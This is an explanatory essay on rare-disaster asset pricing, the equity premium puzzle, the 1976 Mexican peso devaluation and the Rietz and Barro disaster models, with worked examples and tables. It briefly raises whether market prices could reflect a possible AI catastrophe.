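# Rare-disaster asset pricing, survivorship bias and AI catastrophe

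## How asset prices reflect a rare disaster

Rare-disaster asset pricing is a branch of financial economics that explains stock prices and interest rates by the small chance of a very large economic loss, such as a depression or a war on home soil. Investors who fear such a loss pay less for an asset that would fail along with the economy than for one that would hold its value, even in ordinary years and whether or not the loss ever comes. Related research on survivorship bias studies how past returns mislead when the record covers only the markets that lasted. Economists developed both fields with wars, depressions and revolutions in mind, but they also bear on the newer question of which catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) could show up beforehand in stock and bond prices.

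### The pricing rule

An investor who buys a share gives up some spending today and gets some back when the share pays. What matters to her is how much a bit of spending is worth at each of those times. Economists call the value of one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and they assume that it is higher when a person is poorer. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a textbook chapter, derives the price of any asset from this one decision. If the marginal utility she expects to gain from the payoff exceeds what she loses by paying for it, she should buy more; if it falls short, she should sell. The price settles where the two are equal, which gives

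price = the sum, over all possible futures, of probability × payoff × weight.

The weight on a future is marginal utility there divided by marginal utility today, with a further markdown for impatience. Its technical name is the stochastic discount factor. Most of the models discussed here compute it (leaving impatience aside) as

weight = (consumption then ÷ consumption now)^(−θ),

where θ is risk aversion, the number that says how fast marginal utility rises as consumption falls. With θ at 1, halving a person's consumption doubles the weight. With θ at 4, it multiplies the weight by sixteen. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, gives 2 to 4 as the usual range in the finance literature.

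Two assets with the same average payoff can have quite different prices, depending on when they pay. Mehra and Prescott (2003), in *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, give insurance as the classic example. People willingly hold policies with very low average returns because the policies pay when money is short. Stocks, by contrast, tend to pay well when everyone is already doing well.

The real return on an asset is its return after inflation. The risk-free rate is the real return on an asset that pays the same amount whatever happens. No such asset quite exists, so researchers use short-term government bills, which can still lose value through inflation or default. The equity premium is the expected return on stocks minus the risk-free rate.

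### Two futures and two assets

Suppose consumption is 1 today. Next year there is a 98 percent chance that it stays at 1 and a 2 percent chance that a disaster cuts it by 30 percent, to 0.7. A bill pays 1 in either case. A stock is a claim on the economy's output, so it pays 1 if there is no disaster and 0.7 if there is. For now, the example leaves out growth and impatience.

Take θ = 4. The weight on the normal future is 1, and the weight on the disaster is 0.7^(−4), or about 4.16. The bill is then worth 0.98 × 1 × 1 plus 0.02 × 1 × 4.16, which comes to 1.063. The stock is worth 0.98 plus 0.02 × 0.7 × 4.16, or 1.038. The same sums for the other values of θ give this table:

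| Risk aversion θ | Weight on the disaster | Price of the bill | Price of the stock | Stock price measured in bills | Equity premium, points | Risk-neutral probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.009 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.25 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.021 | 1.009 | 0.988 | 0.59 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.92 | 1.038 | 1.021 | 0.983 | 1.06 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 4.16 | 1.063 | 1.038 | 0.976 | 1.69 | 7.8% |

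The bill becomes more expensive as risk aversion rises, as expected for the asset that holds its value in a disaster. The stock's price falls when measured in bills (the fifth column) but rises when measured in consumption goods, which seems counterintuitive at first.

Barro gets the same result and explains it by two effects. Fear of a disaster makes people prefer bills to stocks, but it also makes them want to save more in general, and a stock that keeps 70 percent of its payoff in a disaster is still a way to save for one. When θ is above 1, the second effect is larger. In his baseline, where θ is 3, adding a 1 percent yearly chance that output halves raises the ratio of stock prices to earnings from 14.0 to 24.7.

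In the example with θ = 4, disaster risk lowers the stock's price outright only if the stock would lose more than 76 percent in the disaster. *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing*, a survey of the field by Tsai and Wachter (2015), gives the general condition that, with this kind of utility, a higher chance of disaster lowers stock prices only if dividends respond to the disaster more strongly than θ. The survey also cites evidence against the simple model used here. Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee (2011) found that world stock prices drop when the probability of a political crisis rises. Later models get this result by making dividends fall more than consumption, or by using separate numbers for dislike of risk and willingness to shift spending between years, whereas in the formula above θ measures both. The relative price of stock and bill is therefore a more reliable guide to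 disaster fears than the level of the stock market.

The returns in the example are also odd, because a bill that costs 1.063 and pays 1 loses about 6 percent. Adding impatience and growth to the example fixes this. Both raise the returns on the two assets by the same factor, since people who are impatient or expect to be richer next year need some inducement to save. At θ = 3, Barro's values for impatience (2 percent a year) and growth (2.5 percent a year) would add about 9.5 percentage points to each return.

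### Risk-neutral probability

The last column of the table shows the risk-neutral probability of disaster, which is the actual probability multiplied by the weight on that future, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all futures add up to one. A trader would infer this probability from the stock's price if she assumed that investors care only about average payoffs. If she saw the stock selling for 0.976 bills and knew that it would lose 30 percent in a disaster, she would infer a 7.8 percent chance of disaster, almost four times the actual probability.

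Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis prefer the name "market-based probabilities". Their paper *Market-Based Probabilities* treats the dependence on households' weights as an advantage for policymakers, who can then act in line with what households care about. That seems fair for a central bank weighing costs and benefits, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a forecast, because different chances of disaster can produce the same figure. The 7.8 percent could come from a 2 percent chance of disaster and investors with θ at 4, or from a 5.6 percent chance and investors with θ at 1, and the price of the stock in bills would be the same in both cases.

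### The equity premium puzzle

*The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) presented the best-known difficulty for the pricing rule. Between 1889 and 1978, US stocks earned an average real return of 6.98 percent a year, while short-term, nearly riskless debt earned 0.80 percent. The average premium was 6.18 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.76. Mehra and Prescott's 2003 review reports that, in real terms, a dollar put into stocks in 1926 had grown to $266.47 by 2000, while a dollar put into bills had grown to $1.71.

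To test whether risk could explain the gap, Mehra and Prescott built a model economy with one household standing in for everybody and one stock that pays out all of output. Consumption growth could take only two values, which they chose to match the US average (1.8 percent a year), its standard deviation (3.6 percent) and its slight tendency to reverse from one year to the next. They tried values of θ up to 10 and a full range of impatience, and kept the combinations that gave an average risk-free rate between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium among these was 0.35 percentage points.

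The reason is that nothing very bad happens in this economy. It grows by 5.4 percent in a good year and shrinks by 1.8 percent in a bad one. With θ at 4, the weight on the bad year is about 1.08, compared with 4.16 for the disaster in the example above. Stocks and bills pay off in similar circumstances, so they should earn similar returns.

A higher θ raises the equity premium, but it also tends to make the risk-free rate too high. Consumption grows over time, and people with a high θ dislike being poor now and rich later as much as they dislike risk. They try to borrow against the future, and interest rates rise until they stop. In the 2003 review, Mehra and Prescott use a slightly different version of the model, without the ceiling on the risk-free rate. Setting θ to 10 in that version gives a premium of 1.4 percentage points and a risk-free rate of 12.7 percent. A θ of about 48, combined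 with extreme impatience, reproduces both historical averages, but a small change in θ ruins the fit. Even at θ = 2, the original model has a risk-free rate of at least 3.7 percent, so the low return on bills is as much of a puzzle as the high return on stocks.

The 1985 result changed little under several variations. Letting the firm promise 90 percent of expected output to others, so that stockholders bore all the risk on the remainder, added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the premium. A version with rarer and larger swings in growth raised the maximum premium only to 0.39 percent, but the worst year in that version was a fall of 3.3 percent, a mild recession. Barro credits Rietz (1988) with adding a small chance of a collapse many times deeper.

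The two-future example shows why disaster risk is a promising explanation. At θ = 4, it yields a premium of 1.69 points, nearly five times the 1985 maximum, and lowers the return on bills. Raising θ in an economy without disasters also increases the premium, but it raises the risk-free rate, whereas disaster risk moves both numbers toward their observed values. The premium is still well short of the observed 6.18 points, so much will depend on how deep and how frequent disasters really are.

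There are rival explanations. Mehra and Prescott themselves suspected incomplete markets, in which people cannot insure against some of the risks they face because no available asset pays off when those risks materialize. A later paper, *Average debt and equity returns*, disputes the size of the gap. It allows for taxes, regulatory constraints and the cost of diversifying, uses long-term debt in place of bills, and puts the peacetime difference over the last century at less than 1 percentage point. If that estimate is right, there is a much smaller gap for disaster risk to explain. The historical average may also overstate the expected return on stocks, either because a disaster that investors feared did not occur in the period measured (the peso problem) or because researchers measured a market that happened to last (survivorship bias).

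### Disasters that investors survive, and those they do not

In these models, a rare disaster is an unlikely event that cuts consumption sharply but leaves people alive and at least some assets paying. Tsai and Wachter illustrate this rarity by calculating that, if the yearly probability had been 10 percent, the United States would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of the 65 calm years it enjoyed after the Second World War. The event must also be much larger than ordinary fluctuations would suggest. This makes the risk hard to measure, because those fluctuations carry little information about a collapse, and investors can reasonably go on fearing one after decades without it.

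Barro distinguishes this kind of event from the end of the world, such as an all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision. For pricing purposes, he groups a general default, in which owners lose their property rights on all assets, with the end of the world. So a terminal catastrophe is any event after which no investor can collect on any asset, even if people survive.

If we add a 1 percent chance that everything ends to the example, and scale down the other two probabilities to make room, neither the stock nor the bill pays anything in the new future, so it adds zero to both sums. At θ = 4, the bill's price drops from 1.063 to 1.053 and the stock's from 1.038 to 1.028. Both fall by 1 percent, so the stock still costs 0.976 bills. As long as the world goes on, both assets earn about one percentage point more than before. In Barro's formulas, the probability of the end appears in the same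 place as impatience, and it does not affect the gap between stock and bill returns.

Fear of a survivable disaster makes people save more, which lowers the interest rate on bills, while fear of the end of the world gives them less reason to save, which raises it. But impatience or hopes of faster growth could also raise the rate, and comparing stocks with bills would not show which of these was the cause.

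Real catastrophes seldom fall so cleanly into one class or the other. Four questions help to place them.

1. *Do investors live and keep their property?* If they do not, the event is terminal, and the remaining questions hardly matter.

2. *Does the asset still pay?* The bill in the example pays in full during the disaster. Actual governments have often repaid their debts after wars in money that had lost much of its value, which is a partial default whatever the contract said.

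3. *Does one asset pay better than another?* If the bill also lost 30 percent in the disaster, it would be the same asset as the stock, and the premium would vanish. Barro found that bills clearly beat stocks in purely economic crises such as the Great Depression but did not obviously do so in the two world wars. He suggests gold, diamonds and Swiss bank accounts as better things to have owned in wartime.

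4. *Can the owner collect the payoff?* An asset may be worth a great deal on paper at a moment when nobody can sell it or enforce the claim. The French stock market was closed for parts of 1940 and 1941. After the war Belgium and the Netherlands did not explicitly default on their bills and bonds, but they forced holders to exchange them for illiquid instruments. The problem is sharpest for assets that people buy as protection. A put option, the right to sell stocks at a price fixed in advance, works as insurance against a crash, as the NBER's *Rare Events and Financial Markets* explains, but it protects its owner only if the party that sold it is still able to pay.

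## The Mexican peso before the 1976 devaluation

On 19 April 1954 the Mexican government fixed the peso at 12.50 to the US dollar and kept it there for more than 22 years. Banco de México's chronology, *Regímenes Cambiarios en México a partir de 1954* (2009), dates the end of the peg to 31 August 1976. The peso began to float at 20.50, a loss of 39 percent of its dollar value, and then fell further. Ortiz (1983), in *Dollarization in Mexico*, puts the depreciation at about 45.5 percent, which works out to nearly 23 pesos to the dollar.

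While the peg held, lending in pesos paid well. Time's *MEXICO*, a report from the week of the float, describes Americans who had poured money into peso bonds and savings accounts, seeking returns of 12 percent a year or more. An investor could buy a 25,000-peso bond for $2,000 and collect the equivalent of $240 a year.

Traders could make much the same bet in the forward market, where two parties agree today on the rate at which they will exchange currencies later. A trader can copy a forward purchase of pesos by borrowing dollars and lending pesos, so the discount on forward pesos has to stay close to the gap between peso and dollar interest rates.

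### How the market looked in 1975

An economist testing this market at the end of 1975 would expect traders who use their information well to make errors in both directions that average out to about zero. But the peso had not fallen in twenty-one years, so anyone who bought it at a discount had come out ahead every time. Such a long run of errors on the same side would look like proof that the market was wrong.

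Mexican savers had already had one expensive scare. In 1957 and 1958 the trade deficit widened, the central bank lost almost a fifth of its reserves, and business distrusted the incoming president. By the end of 1958, Ortiz reports, dollar checking deposits in Mexican private banks had passed 30 percent of peso ones. The peg survived, and the savers who had fled to dollars had nothing to show for it. In the last quarter of 1975 the ratio was down to 6.2 percent. (The central bank's annual report for 1976 did notice savers swapping peso assets for foreign ones from 1975 on. Money that left the country would not appear in the deposit ratio.)

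Economists call this difficulty the peso problem. Prices look mistaken in a sample because they reflect the possibility of an event that did not happen in that sample. The phrase was already in use when Krasker (1980) put it in quotation marks in the title of *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. He argued that a small chance of a large change in an exchange rate can invalidate the standard tests of whether a forward market is efficient. His example was the German mark in the hyperinflation of the 1920s.

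In June 1976, just before the float, the three-month forward rate in Chicago was about 13 pesos to the dollar, 4 percent above the peg. Somebody who bought pesos at that rate paid a dollar for pesos worth about 63 cents once the rate reached 20.50. Ortiz cites the figure as a sign that the fall was bigger than people generally expected. That may be right, but the price is also consistent with a small chance of a large fall. If traders thought the peso would either stay at 12.50 or drop to 20.50, a rate of 13 implies a risk-neutral probability of about 10 percent for a drop within three months. A 50 percent chance of an 8 percent fall would have produced nearly the same price.

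### The fair interest gap

Suppose the peso has a 3 percent chance each year of losing 40 percent of its dollar value. On average, that costs a lender 0.03 × 0.40, or 1.2 percent of her money a year. If she cares only about average payoffs and dollar interest is 5 percent, pesos must pay about 6.3 percent to match it (1.05 / 0.988 ≈ 1.063).

The chance of 20 years passing without the devaluation is 0.97^20, or 54 percent. In that case she ends up 27 percent ahead of a neighbour who lent in dollars, and her extra return looks like free money even though the bet was fair. If the devaluation comes at the end of the twentieth year, she finishes 24 percent behind him.

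The gap would be larger if lenders expected the devaluation to happen when they were already poor. A Mexican saver had more reason to worry about this than an American whose income depended little on Mexico.

### What a quiet record can establish

If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, then the chance of n years without it is (1−p)^n.

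| Yearly chance | 20 quiet years | 50 quiet years | 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

A long calm is evidence against high probabilities, but it does very little to distinguish between low ones. The usual statistical standard rejects a hypothesis if it gave the observed record less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, 20 quiet years rule out a yearly chance above about 14 percent. But someone who began with even odds between a yearly chance of 1 percent and one of 3 percent should move only to 60–40 in favour of 1 percent. She would need 99 quiet years to reject 3 percent by the same standard.

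The calm also doesn't show how large a devaluation would be, and the estimated chance of one depends on the starting date. Mexico had abandoned fixed rates in 1938, 1948 and 1954, and the peso lost 26, 44 and 31 percent of its dollar value from one peg to the next. An economist who started counting in 1933 would have found three breaks in 42 years, or about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the calm from April 1954 to the end of 1975 had roughly a one-in-five chance.

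The chance of a devaluation was not constant either. Ortiz gives average inflation of about 3 percent a year from 1956 to 1971 and nearly 15 percent from 1972 to 1976, while the government's long-term foreign debt rose from $4 billion to $16 billion between 1972 and 1976. The peso's stability in the 1960s was therefore poor evidence about the risk by 1976. Bankers seem to have understood this, since Time reported that devaluation rumours had circulated for months.

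### The carry trade

Peso explanations seem too convenient because any return that looks too high could be compensation for a disaster that has not happened yet, which is hard to disprove. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, found a way to quantify some aspects of the unobserved event.

In the carry trade, investors borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in currencies with high ones. They make the same bet as the American bondholder in Mexico, but across many countries. From 1976 to 2009, an equally weighted portfolio of 20 currencies paid an average of 4.8 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percent. US stocks paid 5.8 percent more than bills, but with a standard deviation of 15.6 percent. The carry trade's payoffs were not significantly correlated with the stock market, consumption growth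 or the other usual measures of risk, so ordinary risk did not seem to explain the profit.

An unseen event could explain it in two ways. Traders might lose enormous sums, or they might lose modest sums when an extra dollar is worth unusually much to them, so that they give that outcome a very high weight.

Burnside and colleagues compared the carry trade with an insured version. In the insured version, a trader who buys a foreign currency forward also buys an option to sell it at close to the current rate, and one who sells it forward buys an option to purchase it, which limits the loss. If the ordinary profit were compensation for the risk of a huge loss, the insured trade should earn very little. For six currencies between February 1987 and April 2009, the uninsured trade earned 2.96 percent a year and the insured one 1.58 percent, so insurance reduced the profit by about half.

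The pricing rule then gives the size of the missing loss. Neither trade requires any money up front, so for each of them the weighted payoffs over all possible futures must add up to zero:

(1−p) × average weighted gain in normal months = p × weight in the event × loss in the event.

Here p is the monthly chance of the event. Both p and the weight in the event are the same for the two trades, so they cancel when one equation is divided by the other. What remains is

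uninsured loss = insured loss × (uninsured gain ÷ insured gain),

with both gains weighted. Option prices put the insured loss at 1.05 percent of the bet, on average. The plain average gains were 0.25 and 0.13 percent a month, a ratio of about 1.9, which already suggests an uninsured loss of about 2 percent. With the proper weights the estimate is 2.16 percent, with a standard error of 0.59. This is a bad month, but no catastrophe. The larger 20-currency portfolio really did lose 8.9 percent in March 1991.

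The estimate of the event's probability comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who studied consumption disasters in 24 countries and put it at 1.7 percent a year, or about one month in 700. If a trader gains a quarter of a percent in nearly every month and loses 2 percent once in 700, the gains and losses balance only if the weight on the event is about 93, meaning that money is then worth about 93 times its normal value.

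A higher probability would make the weight smaller but the quiet record less likely. Burnside and colleagues tried three values for the probability. The last column below is calculated backward from their weights, using the formula from the two-future example with θ at 4.

| Monthly chance of the event | Chance of 268 quiet months | Weight in the event | Implied fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
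| 0.14% | 68% | 93 | 68% |
| 0.37% | 37% | 35 | 59% |
| 1.11% | 5% | 12 | 46% |

Even in the last row, consumption falls by almost half within a month. Either traders fear something far worse than an ordinary crisis, or the simple formula understates how much people value money during one. The estimate of 93 has a standard error of 47.5, so the exact figure is unreliable, but we can more safely conclude that the weight is large.

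The researchers admit that their method can always produce some loss and some weight that fit the data. As a check, they repeated the exercise with US stocks bought with borrowed money, with and without put options. This implied a one-month loss on stocks of 18.8 percent and a weight of 67.6. They take the similarity of the two weights as support for the peso explanation, in which case the same event might also help explain the equity premium. The check is fairly lenient, though, because the standard error was 47.5 and many other weights would also have passed.

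Other work mostly agrees on the size of the loss. Burnside and colleagues report that Bates (1996) studied option prices for the German mark and the yen and also concluded that large unseen losses could not explain the puzzle. Jurek (2008) insured the trade with cheaper options that covered only larger currency moves, and still found a clearly positive profit. Using a second set of option prices, from J.P. Morgan, roughly doubles the estimated loss, to between 3.9 and 4.4 percent. If there are many possible events instead of one, the estimate applies to the average loss, so some losses could be very large as long as they are very unlikely.

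The profits also have other possible explanations. Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen (2008) emphasize rare currency crashes that did occur in the data, so their account relies less on an unseen event. Burnside and colleagues concede that a more flexible model of ordinary risk might explain the profits.

Like any put option, the insurance also protects its buyer only if the seller can pay. If some sellers defaulted when the event occurred, losses on the insured trade would no longer be capped, and the estimate of a 2 percent loss would no longer hold.

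### What lenders could still collect

The Mexican devaluation raised no such difficulty, because lenders survived it and could still collect their money. At 20 pesos to the dollar, the 25,000 pesos owed to Time's bondholder fell in value from $2,000 to $1,250, and her yearly interest fell to $150, but she could still change her pesos into dollars. Anyone who had instead lent in dollars, accepting less interest for two decades, could now benefit from having avoided this loss.

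Savers who made the same cautious choice a few years later did worse, because they were right about the peso but could not collect their deposits in full. On 12 August 1982, according to Banco de México, the authorities closed the exchange market and made dollar deposits in Mexican banks convertible into pesos at 69.50 to the dollar. By the end of the month the general rate was 104, so the pesos paid out on a $1,000 deposit were worth about $670.

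Calm prices are therefore weak evidence either way about whether investors have taken the risk of an AI disaster into account. Prices could already reflect a small chance of disaster through a modest extra return, which would look like a mistake as long as no disaster happened. The comparison with the peso holds only for disasters after which people are still alive, contracts are still in force and some currency still has value.

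## The world wars and the Depression in the Rietz and Barro models

Even fifty quiet years in one country are little help in estimating the chance of a collapse, and no help in estimating its size. A century of records from many countries is more useful because it includes some collapses. Economists turned to such records after an attempt to fix Mehra and Prescott's model economy, in which the worst year was only a mild recession.

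### Rietz's crash

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept nearly everything in that economy but added a third kind of year to the good and poor ones: a crash, which has a small fixed chance of following any normal year. Two crashes never come in a row, and after a crash growth goes straight back to its usual rate, with no rebound to make up the lost output. If a crash halves output, the economy needs 38 years of average growth to get back to where it was.

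Rietz chose the good and poor years so that the process, including crashes, matched the average, standard deviation and year-to-year correlation of US consumption growth. This limits the probability of a crash, because an enormous fall, even if rare, accounts for much of the variation allowed by the US data. For a crash that halves output, the highest probability in his results is 0.4 percent a year.

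He looked for combinations that came close to the historical averages, a risk-free rate of 0.80 percent and a premium of 6.18 points. These are three of them:

| Fall in output in the crash year | Yearly chance | Risk aversion θ | Risk-free rate | Equity premium, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 5.3 | 0.89% | 6.15 |
| about 98% | 0.01% | 1.59 | 0.86% | 6.17 |

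The middle row is the best known. With a crash about every 333 years and θ only a little above the usual range, the model produces both a high return on stocks and a low return on bills. The last row describes a crash that Rietz calls unprecedented but conceivable. With a one in ten thousand chance of this crash, the model produces the same pattern with hardly any risk aversion.

To judge whether a halving of output was plausible, Rietz compared it to the Great Depression, when US industrial production per head fell to 52 percent of its 1929 level in three years. But the pricing rule depends on consumption, and by Rietz's own figures, consumption per head fell only to 78 percent of its 1929 level, over four years. That looks more like the 25 percent crash, which needs a θ of nearly 9.

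### Mehra and Prescott's reply

Mehra and Prescott replied in the same journal in 1988 with *The Equity Risk Premium*. They state in the abstract that they do not consider the crash a resolution of the puzzle. They open the paper by recalling that their original claim concerned standard theory when "sensibly restricted", and the dispute is largely about whether Rietz's crash counts as sensible.

Mehra and Prescott's main argument concerned the real interest rate, which falls in Rietz's model when a crash becomes more likely. They supposed that Americans were quite afraid of another depression just after the Second World War, and that the fear then faded. If so, real interest rates should have risen as the war receded, but they did not. Mehra and Prescott made the same argument about nuclear war. The chance of one must have been low before 1945, and higher before the Cuban Missile Crisis than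 after it, but interest rates didn't follow the pattern the model implies either.

They later also objected that the model's disasters were too large. With θ at 10, the model requires a 1% chance each year that consumption falls by a quarter, and the United States had no recorded year with a fall that large.

Barro (2006) responded to both objections in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*. He doubted that the end of the war had made people more afraid of a depression. He also pointed out that nuclear war threatens the repayment of government bills as well as the economy. A greater chance of disaster makes people want bills more, but a greater chance that the government won't honour them makes people want them less, so the model gives no clear prediction for October 1962. This seems a fair answer, although it also makes the theory harder to disprove. To address the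 objection about the size of the disasters, he looked beyond the United States.

### Sixty disasters in thirty-five countries

Barro used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of real GDP per head for the twentieth century. They cover twenty mostly rich countries, plus eight in Latin America and seven in Asia with nearly continuous figures. Russia and China are not among them. Barro counted every fall of 15 percent or more, measured over the whole episode. For example, Dutch GDP per head fell by 52 percent between 1939 and 1945, which he counted as one fall.

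Barro found 65 such falls in GDP and excluded five that followed the end of a war, because GDP dropped in those years as governments stopped buying weapons, while consumer spending mostly held up. One of the five was a 28 percent fall in the United States after 1944. The remaining 60 falls in 35 countries over 100 years give a disaster probability of 60/3,500, or 1.7 percent a year.

The average fall was 29 percent. Twenty-four of the falls were 30 percent or more, and ten of those were at least 45 percent. The two largest, both 64 percent, were in Greece between 1939 and 1945 and in Germany between 1944 and 1946. The largest US fall on the list was the Depression, at 31 percent. Among the twenty richer countries, only Switzerland and the United Kingdom had no qualifying fall during the century.

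The 15 percent threshold is arbitrary, but Barro found that adding another 21 falls of between 10 and 14 percent raised the equity premium in his model by only 0.03 points.

Using GDP is a bigger compromise. A country at war can produce a great deal while its people consume very little, so GDP figures probably understate how much poorer some households became.

### The premium formula

We can use the pricing rule to turn this list into a prediction. Suppose first that all disasters are the same size. Each year, consumption falls by a fraction b with probability p and otherwise stays at 1. For now, we ignore growth, impatience and ordinary fluctuations.

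The weight on the disaster is (1−b)^(−θ). A bill pays 1 in either case, so

bill price = (1−p) + p(1−b)^(−θ) = 1 + p[(1−b)^(−θ) − 1].

The stock pays 1 in a normal year and 1−b in a disaster. Multiplying the weight by this smaller payoff gives (1−b)^(1−θ), so

stock price = 1 + p[(1−b)^(1−θ) − 1].

On average, the bill pays 1 and the stock pays 1 − pb. Since all these numbers are close to 1, the expected return is roughly the average payoff minus the price:

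bill return ≈ −p[(1−b)^(−θ) − 1],

stock return ≈ −pb − p[(1−b)^(1−θ) − 1].

Now subtract the first from the second. Because (1−b)^(1−θ) is just (1−b) times (1−b)^(−θ), most of the terms cancel, leaving

premium = p × b × [(1−b)^(−θ) − 1].

The premium is the chance of a disaster, times the share of the stock's value that it destroys, times the *extra* value of money during the disaster. When disasters come in several sizes, we average the product of the last two factors over all the sizes, which economists write with an E.

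Ordinary ups and downs add a little. If consumption is 2 percent above trend, the stock pays 2 percent more than expected, and the weight is about 2θ percent lower. The stock therefore tends to pay most when money is worth least, and this adds θσ² to the premium, where σ is the standard deviation of growth in normal times. Altogether,

equity premium = θσ² + p·E[b((1−b)^(−θ) − 1)].

The bill return above is also the amount by which disasters lower the risk-free rate. Putting impatience and growth back in gives

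risk-free rate = impatience + θ × growth − ½θ²σ² − p·E[(1−b)^(−θ) − 1].

The third term appears because even mild uncertainty makes people save somewhat more. The last term is larger than the disaster term in the premium because it lacks the factor b. Fear of disaster therefore lowers the return on bills more than it widens the gap between stocks and bills, so the expected return on stocks also falls.

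The formula is exact only for very short periods. In the earlier example, with a 2 percent chance of a 30 percent fall and θ at 4, it gives 1.9 points instead of 1.69. For Rietz's best-known case, a 0.3 percent chance of a halving with θ at 5.3, it gives 0.003 × 0.5 × 38.4, or 5.8 points. The milder fluctuations in his model add another 0.2 to 0.3, which brings the total close to the 6.15 from his more elaborate calculation.

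### One war supplies most of the premium

If θ = 4 and every disaster is a fall of 29 percent, the average on Barro's list, the weight is 0.71^(−4), or 3.94. The disaster term is 0.017 × 0.29 × 2.94, or about 1.5 percentage points, which is well short of the historical premium.

However, using the average fall understates the premium, because the weight rises steeply with the size of the fall. After a fall of 64 percent, consumption is 0.36 of its old level and the weight is almost 60. One such event in 3,500 country-years adds (1/3,500) × 0.64 × 58.5, or about 1.1 points, to the premium. Greece and Germany alone therefore add more than all 60 disasters would if each were of average size.

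Applying the formula to each of the 60 falls separately gives a total of 5.75 points, nearly four times the figure for the average fall. It divides up as follows:

| Event | Number of falls | Contribution to the premium at θ = 4, points |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 13 | 0.26 |
| Great Depression | 16 | 0.28 |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 0.03 |
| Second World War | 18 | 5.07 |
| Depressions after 1945 | 11 | 0.10 |

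The Great Depression, which Rietz had in mind, contributes little to the total. All ten falls of 45 percent or more come from the Second World War, and they account for 85 percent of the total.

This makes the estimate fragile in several ways. National accounts for a country that has just lost a war, and in Germany's case much of its territory, are rough at best. If the true German fall was 55 percent instead of 64, its contribution drops from 1.1 points to less than 0.4. The result is just as sensitive to θ. At θ = 3, a 64 percent fall adds only 0.37 points. (The error could also go the other way, if consumption fell further than GDP.)

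The 60 events are also not independent. In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2009) object that many of the disasters in this kind of count came from only three global events, the two world wars and the Depression. These account for 47 of the 60 events on Barro's list. Barro acknowledges this and offers an alternative count of three global shocks in a century, or 3 percent a year, each milder on average because about half the countries escaped a large fall.

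But the premium depends mostly on one of the three. A single event in 100 years is compatible, at the usual statistical standard, with a yearly chance anywhere from well under 0.1 percent to more than 5 percent. If the yearly chance was 1 percent, the world had a better than one-in-three chance of getting through the century without such a war. The same method would then have given a disaster premium of about 0.7 percentage points for that war-free century.

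This means the historical record can support a wide range of premiums, and the agreement between the model and the market is weaker evidence than 60 disasters would suggest. Investors may still have been right to demand a large premium, because they may have feared something as bad as the Second World War, or worse, long before the war happened.

### What stocks and bills paid

The formula assumes that the bill keeps its full value in a disaster. Barro checked this against actual returns, which he could find for both assets in 21 of his 60 cases. His averages, after inflation, are:

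| Period | Stocks, % a year | Bills, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | −15.3 | 7.5 |
| Depressions after 1945 | −27.8 | 6.7 |
| First World War | −16.0 | −9.0 |
| Second World War | −13.5 | −18.0 |

In the depressions, bills performed as the model predicts. American stocks lost 16.5 percent a year between 1929 and 1932, while bills earned 9.3 percent, largely because falling prices meant each dollar repaid bought more. In Indonesia's crisis of 1997 and 1998, stocks lost 44.5 percent a year, while short-term loans earned 9.6 percent.

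In the wars, unlike in the Depression, neither stocks nor bills were safe. Italian stocks lost 33.9 percent a year from 1943 to 1945, and Italian bills lost 52.6 percent. In France, over the same years, stocks did somewhat worse than bills. With so few countries, we can't say which asset was better.

Inflation caused most of the real losses on bills. In West Germany, price controls hid the inflation until 1948, when the authorities exchanged ten old marks for one new one.

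Stocks did not always hold up much better than bills under inflation, even though they are claims on real businesses. From 1920 to 1922, as Germany's hyperinflation accelerated, bills lost 56.2 percent a year in real terms and stocks lost 50.7 percent. At one point, Daimler's entire market value equaled the price of 327 of its cars. Stocks may have fallen so far because shareholders expected to lose their companies to reparations or communism.

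### Barro's results

To allow for these losses, Barro assumed that in 40 percent of disasters the bill falls in value by the same fraction as the economy shrinks. In those disasters the bill protects investors no better than the stock does, so the disaster part of the premium shrinks by 40 percent. He based the figure on his list of 60 events, 25 of which he judged to have involved a partial default.

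He set impatience at 3 percent a year, growth at 2.5 percent, and σ at 2 percent, and used his 60 falls for the sizes. The results are:

| Case | Stock return | Bill return | Equity premium, points | Premium with company debt, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disasters, θ = 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Baseline, θ = 4 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| θ = 3 | 7.6% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Default in 30% of disasters, θ = 4 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 4.2 | 6.3 |
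| Disaster probability 2.5%, θ = 4 | 4.4% | −0.7% | 5.2 | 7.8 |

The formulas above reproduce the baseline. Reducing the disaster term of 5.75 points by 40 percent gives 3.45 points, and ordinary ups and downs add 0.16. Without any default, disasters would lower the bill's return by 11.5 points, from 12.7 percent to 1.2 percent. Default makes bills less attractive, so their return falls only to 3.5 percent.

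The last column accounts for corporate borrowing. Lenders have a fixed claim on a company's output, so stockholders bear most of the losses. When a company owes 50 cents per dollar of equity, roughly the American ratio at the time, the premium rises by half, to 5.4 points. Barro compares this with an average premium of about 7 points in the seven largest rich economies. To reach 7, he needs a θ of 4.3 with the historical disaster sizes, or 10 if every disaster were a fall of 25 percent.

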